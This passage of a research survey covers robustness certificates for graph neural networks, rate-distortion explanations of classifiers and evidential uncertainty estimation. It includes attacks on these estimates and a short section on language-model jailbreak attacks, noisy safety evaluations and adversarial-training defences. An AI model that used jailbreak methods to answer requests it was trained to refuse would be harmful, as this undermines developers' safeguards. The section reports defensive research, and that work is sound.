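Both methods depend on the inner workings of a particular kind of model. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoided this dependence with randomized smoothing, which makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each and takes the majority vote. The proof uses only the vote, so it works for any graph neural network and covers changes to both links and attributes.

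Suppose the noise flips each bit of the input with probability 0.2, and the attacker flips one bit. That bit has its original value in 80 percent of the noisy copies before the attack and in 20 percent afterwards. Copies with the original value become a quarter as common, and copies with the other value become four times as common.

Now suppose the predicted class wins 90 percent of the votes before the attack. The certificate has to allow for the least favourable way in which those votes could be spread. In that case, the class wins every copy with the original value (80 percentage points) and gets the other 10 points from copies with the flipped value. After the attack the first group counts for 20 points and the second for 40:

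$$0.2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$$

The class still has a majority, so the prediction is certified. If it had won only 85 percent of the votes, its worst-case share would be $0.2 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.4$, and the certificate would fail. The class needs more than 87.5 percent of the votes to be certified. Even when the certificate fails, an attack may not work, because the real classifier might not use that bit at all.

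Choosing the noise is difficult because networks are sparse. Flipping every possible link in Cora-ML with a probability of 1 percent would add about 28 random links per node, whereas the average node has six. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for deleting existing links or attributes and a much lower one for adding new ones. For attributes, a uniform flip probability of 0.1 gave certificates for about two changes per node on average. Deleting with probability 0.6 and adding with probability 0.01 raised this to about ten deletions or three additions.

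The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can count the votes over all possible noise. The researchers drew a million noisy copies and calculated a lower limit for the winning share that holds with 99 percent confidence. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model. Added links were the hardest to certify, and the researchers concluded that none of the models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the links.

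### Many targets and false labels

Certificates for single nodes are too pessimistic about attacks on many nodes. Suppose an attacker may change two links, and two papers far apart in the graph each need two changes near them before their labels flip. The attacker can flip either label but not both, because both predictions are made from the same graph and flipping both would take four changes. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses this to count how many predictions are guaranteed to survive an attack. In most graph neural networks a change affects only nearby predictions, so the method can combine many weak certificates for single nodes into a much stronger one for the whole set. This helps someone who cares about overall accuracy, but a person whose own case depends on one node still needs a certificate for that node.

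None of these methods deals with false labels in the training data, where every change leads to a different trained model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gives the first exact certificate against such labels. It assumes the network is very wide, so that a formula called the neural tangent kernel can describe its training. The formula compares pairs of training examples and replaces adjusting weights step by step with a simpler problem. Computing the certificate then means solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent which labels the attacker flips, and a solver searches for flips that change the prediction.

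The method handles networks about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. Exact certification is already NP-hard for a model with fixed weights, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. The results show that using the links between nodes makes a model more robust to false labels.

### Between attack and proof

Successful attacks set an upper limit on robustness, and certificates set a lower one. The two limits are fairly close for attacks that change words in the Cora-ML dataset. With an ordinary GCN and 12 changes, Zügner and Günnemann certified 54 percent of nodes and found successful attacks on about a quarter, so the true share of safe nodes lies between 54 and roughly 75 percent. Most of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested have only an upper limit, which a better attack could lower further by an unknown amount.

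Other researchers have worked on the weaknesses of these certificates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents certification as a way out of an "endless arms race", but the early methods covered either words or links, not both. Smoothing removed that restriction but requires a million predictions per certificate. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses abstract interpretation to work out the range of values each layer can produce under attack. The method can certify single nodes or the whole network and can also be used for training, but it still covers only graph convolutional networks.

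Results also vary between experiments. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports a spread of more than ten points for many of Nettack's average scores, which is easily enough to change the order of two similar methods. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that some of their attacks on one defence worked only if the model started training from the same random weights. Certificates for changed words and links apply to one set of trained weights, so anyone who retrains the model has to compute them again. The stability bound of von Berg and colleagues covers all sufficiently small networks, but it can only rule out robustness.

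### Language models

Günnemann's group has also developed attacks that get language models to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. The success of these attacks is harder to measure than that of attacks on a citation network, where the correct label is known, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model.

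Beyer and colleagues, including Günnemann, argued in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that this and other sources of noise can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. They examined each stage of an evaluation, from the choice of test questions to the automated judge, and blamed small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges. If an attack succeeds half the time, a test with 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A larger test would reduce that margin but would not correct a biased judge. If the judge labels one in ten harmless answers as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed 10 percent of the time.

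Günnemann worked with Xhonneux and colleagues on a defense for language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for these models because the search for harmful wordings is slow. The team instead trained models against small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which are much quicker to compute. This training also made the models more resistant to the ordinary text attacks that the team tested.

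## Tests of explanations and uncertainty estimates

A classifier's prediction can come with an explanation, which identifies the parts of the input that mattered, and an estimate of its uncertainty. Kutyniok has worked mainly on explanations and Günnemann on uncertainty. An explanation or uncertainty estimate can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Both are hard to check because a labelled photograph does not come with a correct explanation or uncertainty estimate to compare them with. Both groups therefore had to define what makes an explanation or estimate good before they could test for it.

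### Keeping what matters and randomizing the rest

Many explanation methods produce a relevance map, which scores each part of an input by how much the decision depends on it. For years researchers judged these maps mostly by whether they looked sensible. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, including Kutyniok, proposed a definition of relevance in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019). Their rate-distortion explanation (RDE) keeps some parts of the input, replaces the rest with random noise and checks how much the classifier's score changes. If the score hardly changes, the parts it kept must have contained what mattered.

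Let $\Phi$ be the classifier, $x$ the input and $S$ the set of parts to keep. The altered input $y$ agrees with $x$ on $S$ and takes random values everywhere else. The distortion of $S$ is the expected change in the score:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right]$$

The explanation is the smallest $S$ with $D(S) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change tolerated. The name comes from data compression, which has the same trade-off between file size and error in the restored picture.

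For example, suppose a rule outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Parts of the input that are not kept are replaced by noise, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping only $x_1$ preserves the output with probability 3/4, since the output changes only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ both become 0. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ always preserves it. The distortions are 1/8 and 0, so the explanation is $x_1$ alone with a tolerance of 1/8, but needs two parts with a smaller tolerance. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ would work just as well, so there can be several equally good explanations.

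In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) give adversarial attacks as the reason to settle for a probability that a set preserves the output, even though some sets preserve it with certainty. A small, specially designed patch can often change an image classifier's decision. A set of pixels that guarantees the label however the remaining pixels are filled in would have to leave no room for such a patch, so it would cover much of the picture even if the object were small.

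### Why nobody can guarantee the smallest explanation

An input with $d$ parts has $2^d$ possible sets of parts, far too many to try for an image. Wäldchen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some set of at most $k$ parts preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$. They proved that this problem is complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup> for every $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Computer scientists believe this class is considerably harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even checking a proposed set of parts is hard, because it requires counting how many of the possible fillings preserve the output.

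Random sampling can handle most of the counting if the difference between a true probability of 0.900 and 0.899 doesn't matter, but it doesn't help with the search for a small set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping the whole input, which explains nothing, is already within a factor of $d$, so the theorem leaves very little room for a better guarantee.

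The proof is about logical circuits, but it also covers neural networks, because simple networks can imitate these circuits. The obstacle is running time rather than Turing-computability, since a computer could solve the problem by trying every set. The result is also worst-case, so the networks people actually train may be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. Still, if a relevance map from any heuristic of this kind highlights half the picture, a much smaller set might have been enough, and the heuristic has no general way to rule this out.

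Macdonald and colleagues settled for a heuristic. Instead of keeping or dropping each part, they give it a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and mix the original value with noise $n_i$ in that proportion, so that $y_i = s_i x_i + (1 - s_i) n_i$. They then minimize

$$D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes relevance more expensive and the map sparser. Gradient descent finds a solution, though not necessarily the best one. To avoid running the network on many noisy copies at every step, the method follows the approximate mean and spread of the noise through the layers.

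They compared the maps with those from seven other methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, on handwritten digits from MNIST and colour photographs from STL-10. The test starts with pure noise and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. With a good map, the classifier's score should quickly return to its original value. On MNIST it returned fastest with RDE. On STL-10, RDE did better than the other methods when few pixels had been restored, but some of them overtook it as more were restored. For a handwritten six, the RDE map highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight.

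The comparison used only 50 images from each collection, and it favours RDE because the test measures almost exactly what RDE minimizes. It gives good evidence that the heuristic performs this minimization well, but the experiments didn't address whether these maps would help a doctor or an engineer understand a decision better.

### Unfamiliar noise and better building blocks

A common complaint about tests that remove or replace parts of an input is that the altered input looks like nothing in the training data. If noise replaces most of the pixels in a photograph of a dog, for example, the network's response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs of dogs. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, cite studies that found this problem in text, images, tables and graphs, and add that the results depend on how one fills in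 the removed parts.

*The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey by Kutyniok, notes that RDE can use noise better adapted to the data. This only partly answers the complaint, because changing the noise also changes the explanation. Suppose that in realistic data $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 with probability 0.9, independently. Keeping $x_1$ alone then preserves the output with probability 0.99 instead of 0.75, so a user who asked for 95 percent would no longer see $x_2$ in the explanation, even though the rule is the same. An RDE map therefore depends on both the classifier and the noise, and anyone who publishes one should state both.

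Kutyniok's group also adapted RDE to keep or drop components other than pixels. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends it to any representation from which the input can be rebuilt, with experiments on images, audio and simulations of urban environments. CartoonX, the method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), uses wavelets, so an explanation consists of a few smooth regions and edges instead of scattered pixels. Kutyniok's survey includes examples of CartoonX on misclassified images, where the simplified picture can suggest what the network mistook the object for.

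Removing wavelets can also create edges that weren't in the original image, and a reader might mistake these for evidence. In 2023 Stefan Kolek, Kutyniok and others introduced ShearletX, which uses shearlets, a relative of wavelets suited to edges that run in different directions. They mathematically defined such artificial edges and reported that ShearletX did better than earlier masking methods on new measures. As in the first RDE test, the team that designed the method also designed the measures.

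A 2025 paper by Kolek, Kutyniok and others presents an image classifier whose explanation is built into its prediction. The classifier works through a series of questions about an image, such as whether an animal has stripes, and each time selects the question whose answer should be most informative. It learns its questions from the data using CLIP, a model that links images and text, whereas earlier systems of this kind relied on questions from experts or a language model. It outperformed question lists written by language models. The user can see every answer that went into the decision, which avoids the problem of noise. But the answers come from CLIP, so if CLIP wrongly detects stripes, the explanation will contain the same mistake.

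Weinbauer and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same label. Some graphs have no sufficient explanation, because they are contained in larger graphs with a different label. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, one molecule that causes mutations is part of a larger one that doesn't, so no piece of the smaller molecule, not even all of it, can guarantee the label. About 14 percent of the 183 molecules have this problem, and for at least one of them no piece can preserve the label with a probability above 73 percent. Anyone who extends Kutyniok's approach to whole molecules would face this limit even with a perfect classifier. The result doesn't affect RDE on photographs, because for images of a fixed size the whole image is always a sufficient explanation.

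### Counting evidence

A digit classifier may give two digits a probability of 50 percent each because the image is a scrawl that could be either, or because it shows a shoe. The scrawl causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and doesn't go away with more examples. The shoe causes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Ordinary networks don't separate the two, and they often give one digit a very high probability when shown a shoe.

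Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, separate them by estimating how much evidence the training data offer for each class. A neural network first turns the input into a short list of numbers $z$. For each class $c$, the model has learned a density $p(z \mid c)$, which is high where training examples of that class are common. Multiplying the density by the number of training examples in the class, $N_c$, gives a pseudo-count:

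$$\beta_c = N_c \, p(z \mid c)$$

The model adds this to a prior count of 1 for every class, then divides each class's count by the total to get its probability. With two classes and pseudo-counts of (18, 0), the counts become (19, 1) and the first class gets a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. Far from the training data, the pseudo-counts are close to (0, 0), so the counts are close to (1, 1) and the probability is close to 0.5. An ambiguous scrawl might have pseudo-counts of (18, 18). Its probability is also 0.5, but its total count is 38 instead of about 2, which distinguishes it from the shoe.

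This works because a density has to add up to 1 over all possible values of $z$. If training makes it high around the training examples, it must be low elsewhere. Prior Networks, a rival method, need examples of unfamiliar data during training, and nobody can collect examples of everything a model might encounter.

The researchers tested this by showing trained models unfamiliar data and measuring how well the total count separated it from familiar data, with 100 as a perfect score. On Sensorless Drive, a table of measurements from electric motors, they left two classes out of the training data. The Posterior Network scored 88.7, compared with 50.6 for the best rival, a group of separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it scored 77.7, compared with 53.6 for the best single-network rival. But the highest class probability did slightly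 better than the total count, at 80.2, so the extra information didn't help in that test.

The comparison put Prior Networks at a disadvantage because they usually trained on random noise as their examples of unfamiliar data. In one MNIST test, they trained on photographs of clothing instead. They then perfectly identified clothing as unfamiliar, slightly better than the Posterior Network, but scored 78 on handwritten Japanese characters, where the Posterior Network scored 95. This supports the argument that training on one kind of unfamiliar data doesn't prepare a model to recognize another.

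### Evidence from neighbours

*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) also uses a paper's neighbours in a citation network as evidence. It first computes pseudo-counts for each paper from its own text and then averages them over the network. The weights come from PageRank, the random walk that Bojchevski and Günnemann also used for their certificates, so nearby papers usually count most.

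Suppose a paper's text is so unusual that its own pseudo-counts are (0, 0). These counts have a weight of 0.5 in the paper's average, and those of its two neighbours have a weight of 0.25 each. If both neighbours have counts of (18, 0), the average is (9, 0), and adding the prior of (1, 1) gives a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91, for the first class. If one neighbour has (18, 0) and the other has (0, 18), the average is (4.5, 4.5) and the probability is 0.5. The total count is 11 in both cases, so conflict between neighbours makes the label more ambiguous but doesn't reduce the evidence.

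The group had specified this behaviour in advance in three informal axioms. First, the prediction for a node without neighbours should depend only on the node's own features and become less certain as those features become more unusual. Second, certain predictions for a node's neighbours should make the prediction for that node more certain. Third, ambiguous or conflicting predictions for the neighbours should make the node's label more ambiguous. The group proved that the model satisfies all three axioms under mild assumptions. The axioms presuppose that linked nodes tend to be alike, so whether they are right depends on the network.

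The researchers compared the model with 13 other methods on eight datasets. When they left some classes out of training, the model scored 86.3 on Cora-ML at recognizing nodes from those classes as unfamiliar, where guessing would score 50. The best other method scored 83.2. On the largest network, which contains about 169,000 papers, the model scored 74.8 and the best other method 72.4.

The model did much better when the researchers replaced a paper's word data with random numbers. On Cora-ML it still classified 82 percent of these papers correctly by relying on their neighbours, while the other methods shown managed at most 21 percent. Its estimate from the text alone identified the altered papers perfectly. They were easy to identify because the real data record only whether a word occurs, while the replacements included negative numbers and fractions. With random zeros and ones instead,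 its detection score was 89.5. The model also had little confidence in some genuine Cora-ML entries, which was reasonable for one whose abstract began with "Internal Report 97-01".

The model is less reliable with the false links that Günnemann's group studied in its attacks. When the researchers changed links at random, the labels became more ambiguous, but the average amount of evidence stayed the same. They consider this reasonable because a node's new neighbours provide roughly as much evidence as the old ones. But it also means that the evidence count does not reveal tampering. Under the model's averaging rule, an attacker could make the model confidently mislabel a paper by linking it to several papers that the model confidently assigns to a different subject.

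The Graph Posterior Network produces one uncertainty estimate that uses the links between nodes and one that doesn't, and the user has to choose between them. In 2024 Dominik Fuchsgruber, Tom Wollschläger and Günnemann presented a method that avoids this choice by combining evidence from single nodes, their surroundings and larger parts of the graph into one number. It can be added to an already trained network, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar data best for six of the seven kinds of anomaly they tried.

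### Attacks on the estimates

Günnemann's group also tested whether its own uncertainty estimates withstand attacks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) altered images to change the labels that the Posterior Network and three related models assigned. The attacks did not target the uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network's score for using uncertainty to tell attacked images from originals was 67 for small changes and 31 for the largest. If the test had equal numbers of both, guessing would give about 50, so under strong attacks the model was usually more certain about the manipulated image than about the real one.

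Attacks aimed directly at the uncertainty estimates were just as effective. The Posterior Network's score for separating familiar CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers fell from 81.8 to 22.4 when the attacker could change each CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than 1 percent of the brightness range. The other three models did little better. An attacker could also make house numbers pass as familiar data.

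The researchers then used randomized smoothing to certify the models' decisions about whether an image was familiar. At the lowest noise level, the Posterior Network made certified decisions that correctly labelled 99 percent of the house numbers as unfamiliar, but also wrongly labelled 75 percent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. Training on attacked examples mostly shifted the errors from one group to the other. In the conference version, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) report that median smoothing, which takes the median of the estimates for many noisy copies of an input, was more successful and made the models significantly more robust.

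### What the numbers mean

Even without an attacker, it isn't clear what a total count of 20 means. These models belong to a family called evidential deep learning, and *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that well-behaved uncertainty estimates can be hard to obtain with it. Mira Jürgens and colleagues went further in a 2024 paper that analysed how such models learn. They argued that the models' epistemic uncertainty is relative, so it may rank inputs from more to less familiar, but its size doesn't measure how much a model has left to learn.

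In the Graph Posterior Network, Stadler and colleagues set the total amount of evidence according to the length of the list $z$, which is a technical choice. Multiplying that total by ten would turn pseudo-counts of (18, 0) into (180, 0) and raise the probability from 0.95 to about 0.995, with no new data. The results of most of the tests above would barely change, because they only check whether unfamiliar inputs rank below familiar ones. But the change would affect a hospital that wants to refer every case with a count below 20 to a doctor, so the hospital would have to set the threshold from its own cases.

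Kutyniok has recently worked on the same question for predictions of quantities instead of classes. With Christopher Bülte, Eyke Hüllermeier and others, she set out axioms that a measure of uncertainty should satisfy, checked the two most common measures, entropy and variance, against them, and found limitations in both. One difficulty with entropy is that it depends on the unit of measurement. If a tumour's length is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of half a centimetre, the entropy is −0.69. In millimetres the range is 5 and the entropy is 1.61. The doctor knows the same amount in both cases, so a fixed threshold on entropy is meaningless unless everyone uses the same unit.

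Her group's GradPCA, from 2025, detects unfamiliar inputs without estimating density. It calculates how small changes in a network's weights would affect its output for a given input. For familiar inputs, these effects tend to follow a few typical patterns, and GradPCA flags inputs that don't fit them. On standard image benchmarks, it performed more consistently than existing detectors. The group also found that which detector works best depends heavily on whether the network was pretrained on other data, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold for another network.

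The danger in image reconstruction is that a network may add plausible details that aren't there. CHEM, which Kutyniok and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates how much of a reconstructed image consists of such details. It uses wavelets and shearlets to compare features rather than single pixels. It also uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error margins from examples where the true image is known. The team tested CHEM on astronomical images with three kinds of network. Conformal prediction needs no assumptions about how the errors are distributed, but its guarantee holds only on average, for new images that resemble the known examples. A hospital could not rely on that guarantee for a single patient's scan, or after replacing its scanner without collecting new examples.
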